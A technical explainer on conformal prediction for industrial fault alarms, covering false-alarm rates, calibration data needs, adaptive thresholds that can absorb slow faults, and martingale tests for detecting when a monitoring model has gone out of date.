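A sensor that reports every 10 seconds produces 8,640 readings a day. At *α* = 0.001, it would raise about 8.6 false alarms a day, or roughly one every three hours. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) lists high false-alarm rates among the problems that often limit the use of machine-learning detectors in industrial control systems.

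If the operator will accept only one false alarm a year, *α* must be about 3 × 10⁻⁷, because a year has about 3.2 million readings. The smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so the engineer needs about 3.2 million calibration readings, or a full year of fault-free data.

Keeping only each day's highest score doesn't avoid this, because one false alarm a year then means *α* = 1/365, which requires 364 healthy days of calibration data. Recording more often doesn't help either, since it adds chances for a false alarm as well as calibration readings.

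Even a year of calibration data gives only a rough threshold, because the threshold is that year's highest score. If the readings are independent, thresholds set this way produce a long-run average of one false alarm a year across all possible calibration years, but about 5% of those years would give a threshold that averages three or more. An extreme-value fit needs less data because it assumes a shape for the tail. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software can also smooth the calibration scores to produce smaller p-values, but they warn that this loses the conformal guarantee.

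### Correlated readings and many sensors

These counts treat every reading above the threshold as a separate alarm. But a healthy bearing that runs slightly warm may stay that way for an hour, producing 360 high readings in a row. If all false alarms came in such runs, 8.6 a day would amount to one episode about every six weeks. Such runs would greatly reduce the workload, but they would also make calibration less reliable, because 360 nearly identical readings provide little more information than one.

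Correlation over time also breaks exchangeability, because the order of the readings carries information. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* cites a proof that conformal methods still work for many kinds of dependent data, but with a weaker guarantee.

Adding sensors increases the number of false alarms, but the increase is smaller when sensors tend to cross their thresholds together. With 100 independent sensors and *α* = 0.001 for each, at least one raises a false alarm in 9.5% of 10-second intervals, or about 820 times a day. If all 100 always crossed their thresholds together, false alarms would occur in 8.6 intervals a day.

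*Blockwise Joint Conformal Prediction for Simultaneous Multi-Component Condition Monitoring of Hydraulic Systems* (Bùi, 2026) deals with both problems by calibrating on whole blocks of data. The data come from a laboratory hydraulic rig with a cooler, a valve, a pump and an accumulator, each in one of three or four conditions. This gives 144 possible combinations, and each block contains ten one-minute cycles of one combination. A classifier estimates the probability of each condition, and the software lists the conditions it can't rule out. A block's score is its largest error across all four components and all ten cycles, where the error is one minus the probability the classifier gave to the true condition.

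Bùi divided the blocks at random 30 times, using 72 for training, 43 for calibration and 29 for testing. The table gives the average results for one classifier, a random forest, with a coverage target of 95%.

| What the 95% target applies to | All four components covered in one cycle | All four covered in all ten cycles | Average number of combinations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each component separately | 82% | 55% | 2.5 |
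| All components in one cycle | 95% | 88% | 5.8 |
| All components in the whole block | 99% | 95% | 13.7 |

If each component has 95% coverage and their errors are independent, all four are covered 81% of the time (0.95⁴), close to the 82% that Bùi found. If the ten cycles were independent too, coverage of the whole block would be about 13%. Actual coverage was 55% because errors tended to occur in the same blocks.

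Whole-block calibration reached the target but left more possible conditions. With logistic regression, a simpler classifier, an average of 104 of the 144 combinations remained, which would hardly help a technician. Bùi also tried putting the components' errors on a common scale first, which reduced the number to 34 for logistic regression but raised it to 48 for the random forest.

The guarantee depends on the blocks being exchangeable, which Bùi ensured by dividing them at random. When Bùi tested the random forest on cycles in which the rig might not have settled, whole-block coverage fell from 95% to 83%. The study is a preprint, and its text still includes a note that the human authors must check the data, code and results before submission.

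For fault alarms, a plant could use a day as the block and the day's highest score from any sensor as the block's score. The monitor could still raise an alarm as soon as any reading crossed the threshold. Readings within a day could be correlated in any way, but the days would have to be exchangeable, which isn't true of days in January and July. Some methods try to adapt to such changes. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026), for example, gives calibration scores different weights.

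### When most alarms are false

Even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false, because faults are rare. Suppose a utility has 1,000 transformers, five of which are developing a fault this year. Its monitor detects 90% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 2% of healthy transformers per year:

- True alarms: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- False alarms: 995 × 0.02 = 19.9
- Share of alarms that are true: 4.5 / (4.5 + 19.9) = 18%

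If the false-alarm rate is 10% instead, there are 99.5 false alarms and only about 4% of alarms are true.

Whether that is acceptable depends on costs. If an inspection costs 5% of the loss it would prevent, inspecting after every alarm is worthwhile when 18% of alarms are true but not when 4% are. Half of the alarms would be true if the false-alarm rate were about 0.45% per healthy transformer per year, or one false alarm in 220 transformer-years.

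No single transformer can provide that much calibration data, but 1,000 transformers accumulate 220 transformer-years in less than three months. The engineer would have to assume that the transformers are comparable, and the data would still cover only one season.

### False-discovery control

An engineer can also limit the share of alarms that are false instead of the share of healthy machines that trigger one. The false-discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, counted as zero when there are none. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With one p-value for each of *m* machines, the software:

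1. sorts the p-values from smallest to largest
2. finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most *k*·*q*/*m*, where *q* is the chosen limit
3. raises an alarm for the *k* machines with the smallest p-values, or for none if no *k* qualifies

With 1,000 transformers and a limit of 10%, the software can flag five only if the fifth-smallest p-value is at most 0.0005, which requires at least 1,999 calibration scores. Flagging only one requires a p-value of at most 0.0001, and so at least 9,999 scores.

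All the p-values use the same calibration set, so they are not independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that if the calibration scores happen to be low, every new reading looks more unusual. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps the false-discovery rate below the limit, provided the healthy readings are independent of one another and of the calibration data. A heatwave that warms every transformer would break that condition.

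Other ways of combining p-values can give far more false alarms than intended. Fisher's method, which tests whether a whole group is healthy, should give a false alarm 5% of the time at its usual setting. Bates and colleagues calculated that the rate is about 20% when the data sets are large and there are three new readings for every calibration reading.

*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that the false-discovery rate is an average, so the share of alarms that are false can be much higher in any one batch. If the whole fleet is healthy, every alarm is false, and a 10% limit then means that at most one check in ten raises any alarms. The paper develops bounds on the actual share in a batch.

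### Control charts and persistence rules

Burger proposes showing operators conformal p-values on a control chart. The software combines the readings from all the sensors into one score, plots its p-value over time, and raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below a line at *α*. A single chart is easier to read than a separate one for every sensor, but it doesn't show which sensor caused the alarm.

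Burger also suggests setting *α* to 0.0027, to match the false-alarm rate of the usual three-sigma limits on both sides of the average. This setting requires at least 370 calibration readings. That rate may suit a factory that measures a few parts per shift, but with a reading every 10 seconds, it produces a false alarm about once an hour. In Burger's simulated examples, the conformal chart was more sensitive to a shift than the ordinary one, even with normally distributed data. Three-sigma limits already have the intended false-alarm rate for such data, so the conformal limit may have been lower by chance.

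A persistence rule reduces false alarms by requiring several high readings in a row. If readings are independent and each has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, the chance that three in a row cross it is one in a million. With a reading every 10 seconds, the rule cuts false alarms from 86 a day to about one every four months.

Correlation between successive readings removes most of this benefit. If a high reading has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the 86 high readings form about 8.6 runs a day. About seven of those runs last at least three readings, and each would still give the operator a false alarm.

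Persistence also affects detection delay. The table compares persistence with a single, higher threshold that has the same false-alarm rate of about one in a million. The comparison assumes independent, normally distributed residuals and a fault that raises their average by a fixed amount.

| Increase caused by the fault, in standard deviations | Average delay with three readings in a row above 2.33 | Average delay with one reading above 4.75 |
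|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 14 readings | about 130 readings |
| 4 | 3.3 readings | 4.4 readings |
| 6 | 3.0 readings | 1.1 readings |

The persistence rule finds small, lasting faults much sooner but is slower to report large, sudden ones. With ten-minute averages, it would take half an hour to report the largest fault in the table, compared with about 11 minutes for the single threshold. A plant can use both rules together, but it will then get false alarms from both.

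The conformal guarantee for single readings doesn't give a false-alarm rate for runs of three. To get one, an engineer can take the lowest score in each run of three consecutive readings and use the highest of these as the day's score. Calibrating on healthy days then limits the share of days with a false alarm, as long as the days are exchangeable.

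## Can a threshold stay valid when sensor conditions change?

A conformal threshold keeps its false-alarm rate only while new healthy scores are exchangeable with the calibration scores. A heatwave, a new load or a replaced sensor can suddenly break that exchangeability. Engineers can correct the threshold in several ways, but methods that require fewer assumptions about the change also give weaker guarantees about false alarms.

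### A threshold for each operating state

If a pump's start-ups produce higher scores than steady running, the engineer can compare each start-up only with earlier start-ups:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores from the same state at least as large as the new one) / (nₛ + 1)

where *nₛ* is the number of calibration scores from that state. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction, after the painter's grids. It keeps the false-alarm rate at or below *α* in every state, as long as healthy readings within each state are exchangeable. The mix of states can change freely, so a plant that doubles its start-ups doesn't need a new threshold.

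No single threshold worked for all loads on Jensen and colleagues' motor rig. They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a random faulty recording scores higher than a random healthy one. When they left one load out of training, the AUC was at least 0.95 at each of the three loads taken separately, but only 0.90 when they pooled the loads.

The drawback is that each state needs 999 healthy scores at *α* = 0.1%. A state that accounts for 2% of ten-minute averages supplies about 1,050 a year, so splitting a year's scores into hot and cold weather would leave at least one group with too few. A state the plant has never entered has no scores.

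A fleet can supply some of the missing data. In *Mondrian conformal anomaly detection for fault sequence identification in heterogeneous fleets*, Farouq, Byttner and colleagues (2021) monitored district-heating substations, which transfer heat from a shared network to buildings. They compared each substation with a sub-fleet of similar ones, chosen by nearest neighbours or clustering. The method doesn't need labelled data or a list of operating states, because a change such as a cold spell affects the whole sub-fleet. It also identifies the full sequence of unusual readings, without a preset length, for an engineer to examine.

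Farouq and colleagues checked these runs with a domain expert and concluded that the method could be useful for diagnosis. But checking only the runs the software picked out can't reveal the faults it missed. Small sub-fleets also limit how low the threshold can be set. With one score from each of 30 similar substations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/31, or about 3%. In a fleet of 1,000 healthy substations, a threshold at that level would allow about 32 false alarms per check.

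### Reweighting old data

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to keep one pool of calibration scores when only the frequencies of the inputs change, by giving each score the weight

w(x) = P<sub>new</sub>(x) / P<sub>old</sub>(x)

This is the likelihood ratio. A score from a condition that is now five times as common counts five times. The p-value becomes

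p = [w(x) + total weight of the calibration scores at least as large as the new one] / [w(x) + total weight of all calibration scores]

With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* illustrates the method with two groups of data. In a plant, these could be cool and hot days. Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration scores come from cool days and 100 from hot days, but hot days now make up half of the readings. Each cool score gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and each hot score gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The threshold now depends heavily on only 100 scores, and a common formula estimates how much information is left:

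effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Here, the 1,000 weighted scores are worth about as much as 360 unweighted ones. For a new hot reading, the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. A monitor set to *α* = 0.1% could therefore never raise an alarm on a hot day, however hot the bearing became.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from NASA airfoils, splitting the data at random 5,000 times and aiming for intervals with 90% coverage.

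| Test data | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as calibration | None | 90.2% |
| Shifted conditions | None | 82.2% |
| Shifted conditions | Exact likelihood ratio | 90.8% |

The shift almost doubled the share of values outside the intervals, and weighting corrected this on average. However, coverage varied more from one split to the next with weighting, which *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) also attributes to the smaller effective sample. Coverage at a single plant could therefore be far from the target even with perfect weights.

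The weights in this table were exact because the researchers created the shift themselves. Plant operators have to estimate them from current inputs, which is easy when the shift involves two kinds of weather but much harder when it involves dozens of sensors.

A rare condition can also weaken a guarantee for the particular calibration set an engineer has. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where the likelihood ratio is about 21 in one small region and 0.99 elsewhere. Under the formula above, the effective sample would shrink by less than a quarter, but a guarantee scaled to the largest ratio is as weak as if the calibration set were about 21 times smaller. The paper shows that running the weighted threshold at a stricter level can give a guarantee for most calibration sets, and identifies when this gives narrower intervals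 than two alternatives.

Weighting cannot help with a load that never occurs in the calibration data, because there are no scores to weight. It also fails after a concept shift, such as the coolant change in Letzgus's study, because the old scores no longer apply.

### Giving recent data more weight

When engineers don't know what has changed, they can give older scores less weight. A common choice is *wᵢ* = *ρ*<sup>*n*−*i*</sup>, with *ρ* just below 1, so the newest of the *n* scores has a weight of 1 and each earlier score has slightly less weight than the one after it.

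Barber and colleagues proved in 2023 how far the false-alarm rate can then rise. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* restates their bound for alarms:

false-alarm rate ≤ α + Σᵢ wᵢ·dᵢ / (1 + Σⱼ wⱼ)

The number *dᵢ* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence of scores would change if the new score and the *i*-th score swapped places. If the scores are exchangeable, every *dᵢ* is zero and the limit is *α* again.

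Suppose a technician replaced a sensor 200 readings ago, healthy scores are independent, *ρ* is 0.99 and *α* is 1%. Scores from the old sensor still hold about 13% of the weight, so the false-alarm rate is at most about 14%. After 500 readings, this limit falls to 1.7%. With 1,000 equally weighted scores, 800 of them from the old sensor, the limit would be 81%. These limits are worst cases. An engineer can't calculate the actual limit because nobody knows the values of *dᵢ*.

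Forgetting faster makes the calibration set effectively smaller. With *ρ* = 0.99, the weights add up to no more than 100, so the smallest possible p-value is about 1%. The method also gives last summer's data almost no weight this summer, when they may be the most relevant. It discounts data from the healthy machine as quickly as data from the old sensor. After 500 readings from a failing bearing, or about three and a half days of ten-minute averages, more than 99% of the weight is on scores from the failing bearing.

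### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data change. Their method replaces the fixed *α* with a working level *αₜ*, which the software corrects after every observation:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − errₜ)

Here *errₜ* is 1 if the latest value fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The monitor raises an alarm when a value falls outside the interval. A lower *αₜ* means a higher threshold, and *γ* sets the size of the correction.

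Take *α* = 0.01 and *γ* = 0.005, starting at *αₜ* = 0.01. One alarm changes *αₜ* to

0.01 + 0.005 × (0.01 − 1) = 0.00505

Each quiet reading then adds 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005, so it takes 99 quiet readings to get back to 0.01. One alarm in 100 readings is the target rate of 1%.

A second consecutive alarm lowers *αₜ* to 0.0001, and a third takes it below zero, where the method sets the threshold to infinity. The monitor then can't raise an alarm for 97 readings. With ten-minute averages, half an hour of alarms would silence it for 16 hours.

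Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks, with a target of 90% coverage, and it performed well on all of them. On the four stocks they show in detail, coverage over two-year periods varied no more than would be expected by chance, while coverage with a fixed level sometimes fell far below the target. During the 2008 financial crisis, for example, the fixed level failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

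The long-run guarantee follows from the update rule. Below zero, *αₜ* can only rise, because there are no alarms. Above 1, it can only fall, because every reading raises one. It therefore always stays between −*γ* and 1 + *γ*, and adding up all the corrections over *T* readings gives

|alarm rate over T readings − α| ≤ [max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ] / (T·γ)

After 10,000 readings, or about ten weeks of ten-minute averages, the right-hand side is 0.995/50 ≈ 0.02. The formula therefore guarantees only that the average is within about 2 percentage points of the 1% target. Even a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet that guarantee.

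A larger *γ* tightens the bound but makes the threshold jump after each alarm:

| γ | αₜ after one alarm, starting from 0.01 | Promised accuracy after 10,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0095 | within 20 percentage points |
| 0.005 | 0.00505 | within 2 percentage points |
| 0.05 | −0.0395, so no alarms for 79 readings | within 0.2 percentage points |

The limit on excess alarms is much tighter than the formula suggests. Because *αₜ* never falls below −*γ*, the number of alarms can exceed 1% of readings by at most (0.01 + 0.005)/0.005 = 3. In 10,000 readings, there can be at most 103 alarms. This limit might spare operators some false alarms, but it also restricts alarms when the machine is failing.

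### When a fault becomes normal

In the stock-market test, every value outside the interval was an error, because the interval was supposed to contain all of them. In fault detection, an alarm on a failing machine is correct. Without labels, the software can't tell it from a false alarm, so the update treats both as errors. It controls the alarm rate, which combines the two:

alarm rate = (1 − π)·f + π·d

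where *π* is the share of readings that come from faulty equipment, *f* is the false-alarm rate per healthy reading, and *d* is the share of faulty readings that raise an alarm. If 5% of readings are faulty and the method holds the alarm rate at 1%, *d* can't exceed 20%, even with no false alarms. If all 10,000 readings come from a failing machine, at least 9,897 of them pass without an alarm. After the first few alarms, the operator would see about one alarm per 100 readings, as before the fault.

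A slow fault may not cause even that first burst. Suppose a bearing warms by 0.1 °C a day relative to the model's prediction, and single residuals have a standard deviation of 2 °C. The engineer sets *α* to 1% and recalibrates the threshold every day on the previous 30 days. New residuals average only 1.5 °C above those in the calibration set, so about 4% of readings raise an alarm. A year later the bearing is 36 °C hotter and the alarm rate is still 4%. Adaptive conformal inference would lower the rate to 1%, leaving only the fixed temperature limit to protect the machine.

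*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection*, a paper by IBM researchers, reports absorption in its own tests. Its method detects the start of an anomaly, then "quickly adapts to the new anomalous distribution". The paper counts this as an advantage because it reduces the number of alarms. That is reasonable if someone acts on the first alarm, but otherwise the monitor stops raising alarms while the machine is still failing. An attacker could also cause absorption on purpose by changing the readings slowly.

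### Ways to limit absorption

The most direct remedy is to update the threshold only after someone has checked the machine. The software leaves the alarm out of the update if the inspection finds a fault and counts it as an error if the machine is healthy, so the update responds to false alarms. The inspections are expensive, and if 1% of ten-minute averages trigger an alarm, one signal would need about 526 a year. Using one score per day would cut that to about four, but the 10,000 steps in the long-run bound would then take 27 years.

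Keeping a frozen reference, a set of confirmed healthy data that the software never updates, takes less work. The engineer compares new data with both this set and recent data. In the warming-bearing example, a threshold calibrated once on the healthy machine would be about 4.7 °C. After 50 days, more than half of the readings would exceed it.

In *Adaptive Design of Alarm Systems in Industrial Processes*, Asaadi, Aslanseefat and colleagues compare recent readings with fault-free data and set two limits on the difference. Their software finds the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the latest 200 readings and that of the fault-free data. In a case study of the flow into a tank, a gap below 0.20 meant that conditions were unchanged, a gap between 0.20 and 0.45 meant a shift, and a larger gap meant a fault. After a shift, the software adjusts the alarm threshold or notifies the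 operator.

For the warming bearing, a gap of 0.20 corresponds to a rise of about 1 °C and a gap of 0.45 to about 2.4 °C. The software would therefore misclassify the fault as a shift from about day 10 and correctly classify it as a fault from about day 24. That is much better than never detecting it, but the software would also classify a harmless change of 2.4 °C as a fault. Asaadi and colleagues suggest that operators can disregard an alarm when the adjusted threshold shows the reading to be normal. Between days 10 and 24, that advice could lead an operator to dismiss a correct alarm.

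An engineer can also limit how far the threshold moves without approval. With a cap of 3 °C, the warming bearing's threshold would stop at 7.7 °C, and the average residual would pass it after 77 days. With a tighter cap, the monitor would catch the fault sooner but raise more false alarms after a harmless change, such as new coolant. In adaptive conformal inference, the engineer can keep *αₜ* above a small positive value so that the monitor can always raise an alarm. The long-run bound then no longer holds, because alarms can continue for as long as the fault does.

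### Tests of adaptive thresholds

Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems via Conformal Deep Autoencoder*, combined an autoencoder with a conformal threshold and added temporal quantile adjustment, which changes the threshold as the data shift. They report that the method kept the false-alarm rate under control on a public data set with both accidental and attack-induced anomalies. They claim a statistical guarantee for the conformal step but describe the adjustment's benefit over time as empirical. The adjustment therefore needs to be retested at each plant, including on faults that develop so slowly that the threshold could adapt to them and miss them.

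The IBM method, released in April 2026, uses time-series foundation models, networks pretrained on large collections of time series that can forecast a new signal without further training. It works in four steps:

1. The model forecasts each reading from up to 15 steps ahead, which gives 15 errors per reading.
2. The software turns each error into a weighted conformal p-value.
3. The median of the 15 p-values is the anomaly score, so a single poor forecast can't cause an alarm.
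4. After every ten readings, the software adjusts the weights so that recent p-values spread more evenly between 0 and 1, as they would for healthy data.

The method can learn which past errors to weight most, and these need not be the most recent. If errors follow a daily cycle, for example, it can give more weight to errors from the same time on earlier days.

The researchers tested it on seven public single-signal datasets. The table gives average results with Chronos, one of three foundation models they used. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faulty readings detected; a perfect score is 1. Calibration error is the gap between stated and actual false-alarm rates.

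| Threshold | Adjusted F1 | False-alarm rate per healthy reading | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive weights | 0.912 | 7.7% | 0.025 |
| Fixed conformal | 0.863 | 11.1% | 0.038 |
| Normal distribution | 0.716 | 12.3% | 0.075 |

Adaptation improved all three measures, but a false-alarm rate of 7.7% still means about 11 false alarms a day for ten-minute averages. The rate also varied more between collections than between methods. The researchers used the labels to choose the threshold with the best F1, which a plant without labelled faults can't do.

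The adjusted F1 score also doesn't show when a detector absorbs a fault by adapting to it. The score counts a whole anomaly as detected if the monitor flags any reading during it, so a detector that raises one alarm and then adapts to the fault gets full credit. The adaptive method scored only 0.355 out of 1 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't use this adjustment, compared with 0.310 for the fixed conformal threshold.

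### Adapting the model instead

An engineer can leave the threshold alone and change the model so that residuals from healthy equipment stay small in new conditions. Test-time adaptation updates the model on incoming data during use, so the model can also adapt to a fault and mask it, just as an adaptive threshold can.

Sun and Fink's method, TARD, is designed to prevent this by restricting the inputs to the adaptation. An autoencoder learns healthy behaviour from one set of operating conditions and then stays fixed. A small second network receives only the control variables, such as air and water flow, and predicts a correction to the autoencoder's output. A rise in pressure with no change in the controls can't alter the correction, so the rise stays in the residual.

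TARD was tested on two experimental facilities that pump mixtures such as air and water through pipes. It was compared with two versions of the same approach, one without adaptation and one using AdaBN, a method that adjusts the network to each new batch of data, including the sensor readings.

| Facility and fault | F1 without adaptation | F1 with AdaBN | F1 with TARD | AUC without adaptation | AUC with TARD |
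|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cranfield, blocked air line | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Cranfield, blocked separator inlet | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Cranfield, open bypass | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| PRONTO, air leak | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| PRONTO, diverted flow | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

For the air leak, AdaBN did worse than no adaptation, as you would expect if it had adapted to the fault. TARD improved both F1 and AUC on the two PRONTO faults. For the blocked air line, however, its AUC didn't change, so it was no better at separating faulty from healthy readings, and its higher F1 probably comes from more frequent alarms. A blocked line may also change the air flow, which TARD treats as a control variable and adapts to.

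The F1 values at Cranfield are also less impressive than they look, because faults fill most of the recordings. According to Sun and Fink's list of fault times, the air line was blocked for 9,735 of 14,599 seconds. A monitor that raised an alarm every second would have an F1 of at least 0.80, higher than TARD's 0.70.

In a September 2026 study, Jensen and colleagues changed both the model and the threshold. Their network reconstructs one type of measurement from the others, such as vibration from current and temperature. This makes it harder for the network to copy a fault from its input to its output. When they trained it without the three highest loads of a 5.5-kilowatt motor, its overall AUC for detecting one broken rotor bar was 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a network that combined all the sensors. At full load, their network's AUC was only 0.61, not much better than chance.

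The threshold is a running average of healthy scores at the current load plus a multiple of their standard deviation. Only scores below a second, lower limit update the average. This keeps sudden faults out of the baseline, but a fault that grows slowly enough can still enter it.

Jensen and colleagues report high F1 scores with this threshold. They don't list false-alarm rates, so the last column gives rates calculated from their accuracy, precision and recall.

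| Test | Loads left out of training | F1 | Faulty windows missed | Healthy windows with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5-kilowatt motor, one broken rotor bar | None | 0.969 | 2.7% | about 17% |
| The same | 50%, 75% and 100% | 0.937 | 8.4% | about 6% |
| Second motor rig, all faults | None | 0.993 | 0.1% | about 30% |
| The same | 2 and 4 newton-metres | 0.968 | 0.3% | about 61% |

F1 stays high in the last row because about 91% of the test windows were faulty, so false alarms on most of the healthy ones had little effect on it. In a plant where nearly every window is healthy, the same monitor would raise alarms almost constantly. The gate may be part of the cause, because if a new load pushes healthy scores above it, the software never updates the average for that load and the false alarms continue.

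In another test, Jensen and colleagues mixed healthy and faulty windows but began each load with healthy ones, so that the threshold could settle before a fault appeared. The threshold then missed only 0.1% of faulty windows. Plant operators can't count on that order, since a machine may already be failing when it first reaches a new load.

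## When has the monitor itself become unreliable?

Months of readings together may show that a model or its calibration is out of date, even if no single reading looks alarming. Engineers don't know when a plant will change, so they have to keep checking, but ordinary statistical tests aren't designed for repeated use.

### Why a daily test ends up rejecting a sound model

Suppose an engineer compares each day's residuals with the calibration set and declares the model out of date if the p-value is below 1%. If the days are independent, a sound model has a 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵ = 97% chance of being wrongly declared out of date at least once in a year. Testing all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest day's, delays false alarms but doesn't prevent them.

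In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) use simulated data to show that repeated checking can make a statistical bound unreliable. They computed a standard lower bound on an average, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met that target when they checked it once per data set. When they rechecked it as new values arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at some point quickly passed 10%.

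An engineer can divide the allowed lifetime probability of a false alarm among the tests. For example, levels of 0.06/(π²*i*²) for the test on day *i* add up to 1%. By day 365 the level is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, so only an extreme change would trigger an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections lose a lot of power because they ignore the overlap between successive tests.

False alarms can also accumulate in detectors that test one window of data at a time. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2023) presents a method that checks whether a network is confident about fewer inputs than it should be. The method needs no labels and worked well on images, but it has this weakness because it tests every window at the same significance level.

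### Betting that something has changed

A conformal test martingale allows continuous checking. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe an imaginary gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the data are not exchangeable:

1. The software ranks each new score among all the scores so far and converts the rank into a p-value, breaking ties at random. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.
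2. It multiplies the stake by *f(p)*, a function that is never negative and averages 1 over that range.
3. The expected stake therefore stays at 1 as long as the data are exchangeable.

Ville's inequality limits how often the stake can grow large by luck:

P(the stake ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

An alarm set at *c* = 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the monitor runs and however often the engineer checks it.

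One possible bet is *f(p)* = 0.5/√*p*. It gains when *p* is below 0.25 and loses otherwise. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, so three in a row multiply it by 125 and raise an alarm.

On healthy data, the stake usually shrinks. The average of log *f(p)* is log 0.5 + 0.5 ≈ −0.19, so a typical step multiplies the stake by e<sup>−0.19</sup> ≈ 0.82. The expected stake stays at 1 only because of very rare lucky runs. After a healthy year of ten-minute averages, the typical stake is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁰⁹. An alarm would then require 6,311 p-values of 0.01 in a row, which would take about 44 days.

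Vovk and colleagues used a more cautious bet, but their median stake still fell to 10⁻¹⁷²⁰ after a million healthy observations. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the detection delay can grow in proportion to the healthy history. In one of its examples, the delay is at least about 9% of that history, so after two healthy years it would be more than two months.

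### Restarting the bet

Two older methods, CUSUM (cumulative sum) and Shiryaev–Roberts, avoid this delay by restarting the bet. Their classical versions need strong assumptions about the data before and after the change, as *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) notes. The conformal versions replace those assumptions with exchangeability before the change:

CUSUM: Cₙ = f(pₙ) · max(Cₙ₋₁, 1)

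Shiryaev–Roberts: Rₙ = f(pₙ) · (Rₙ₋₁ + 1)

CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts both start at zero. CUSUM resets the stake to 1 whenever it has fallen below 1, while Shiryaev–Roberts adds a new stake of 1 to its running total at every step.

In exchange, the engineer gives up the lifetime guarantee. With a threshold of *c*, the average time to a false alarm is at least *c* readings, but a false alarm will eventually happen. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, generalise this approach. An e-detector is a non-negative quantity *M* that, on unchanged data, satisfies

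E[M at time τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every rule that decides when to stop, where *τ* is the stopping time. If the rule is to stop when *M* reaches *c*, then *M* is at least *c* at that time, so E[*τ*] must be at least *c* too.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that restarting can also preserve the lifetime guarantee. Their software starts a new bet at every reading *k* with a stake of *wₖ*, and the stakes add up to at most 1. The table shows how this affects the delay after one healthy year of ten-minute averages, assuming every later p-value is 0.01 and *wₖ* = 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)].

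| Method | Threshold | False-alarm guarantee | Readings until alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet, never restarted | 100 | At most a 1% chance of ever having one | 6,311 (44 days) |
| Weighted restarts | 100 | At most a 1% chance of ever having one | At most 17 (under 3 hours) |
| CUSUM | 525,600 | At least ten years on average before one | At most 9 (90 minutes) |

An average of ten years before a false alarm still allows early ones. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the chance of a false alarm within the first *m* readings is at most *m/c*, which is 10% for the first year here. In their simulations, weighted restarts cut the median delay by a factor of up to about 350. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also average several bets of the form *θp*<sup>*θ*−1</sup>, a family that includes 0.5/√*p*, so the engineer doesn't need to know in advance which bet suits the change.

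### When healthy data break the guarantee

All these guarantees depend on exchangeability, and correlation between successive readings breaks it. Suppose a healthy bearing runs slightly warm for an hour, and each of its six ten-minute averages has a p-value of 0.05. Each average multiplies the stake by 2.24, so together they multiply it by 125. Six such values in a row would be extremely unlikely if the readings were independent, but healthy bearings commonly run slightly warm for an hour.

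*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) warns that this dependence can carry over from the model's forecast errors to the monitor's scores, and that overlapping data windows and adaptive updates can make it worse. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new observations in randomly shuffled batches. Using one score per day also helps, but neither approach removes seasonal differences.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) tests a model by betting against its predictions, which doesn't require the data to be exchangeable or stationary. If the model gives a probability for each possible next state of a machine, the software can test whether the observed states are consistent with those probabilities. The probabilities must, however, account for any dependence between states.

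The bet can also adapt to a shift, as an adaptive threshold can. The software ranks each score among all earlier ones, so new readings stop looking unusual as readings from after the change accumulate. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) calls this test-time contamination. It stopped the stake from growing in some of Vovk and colleagues' tests.

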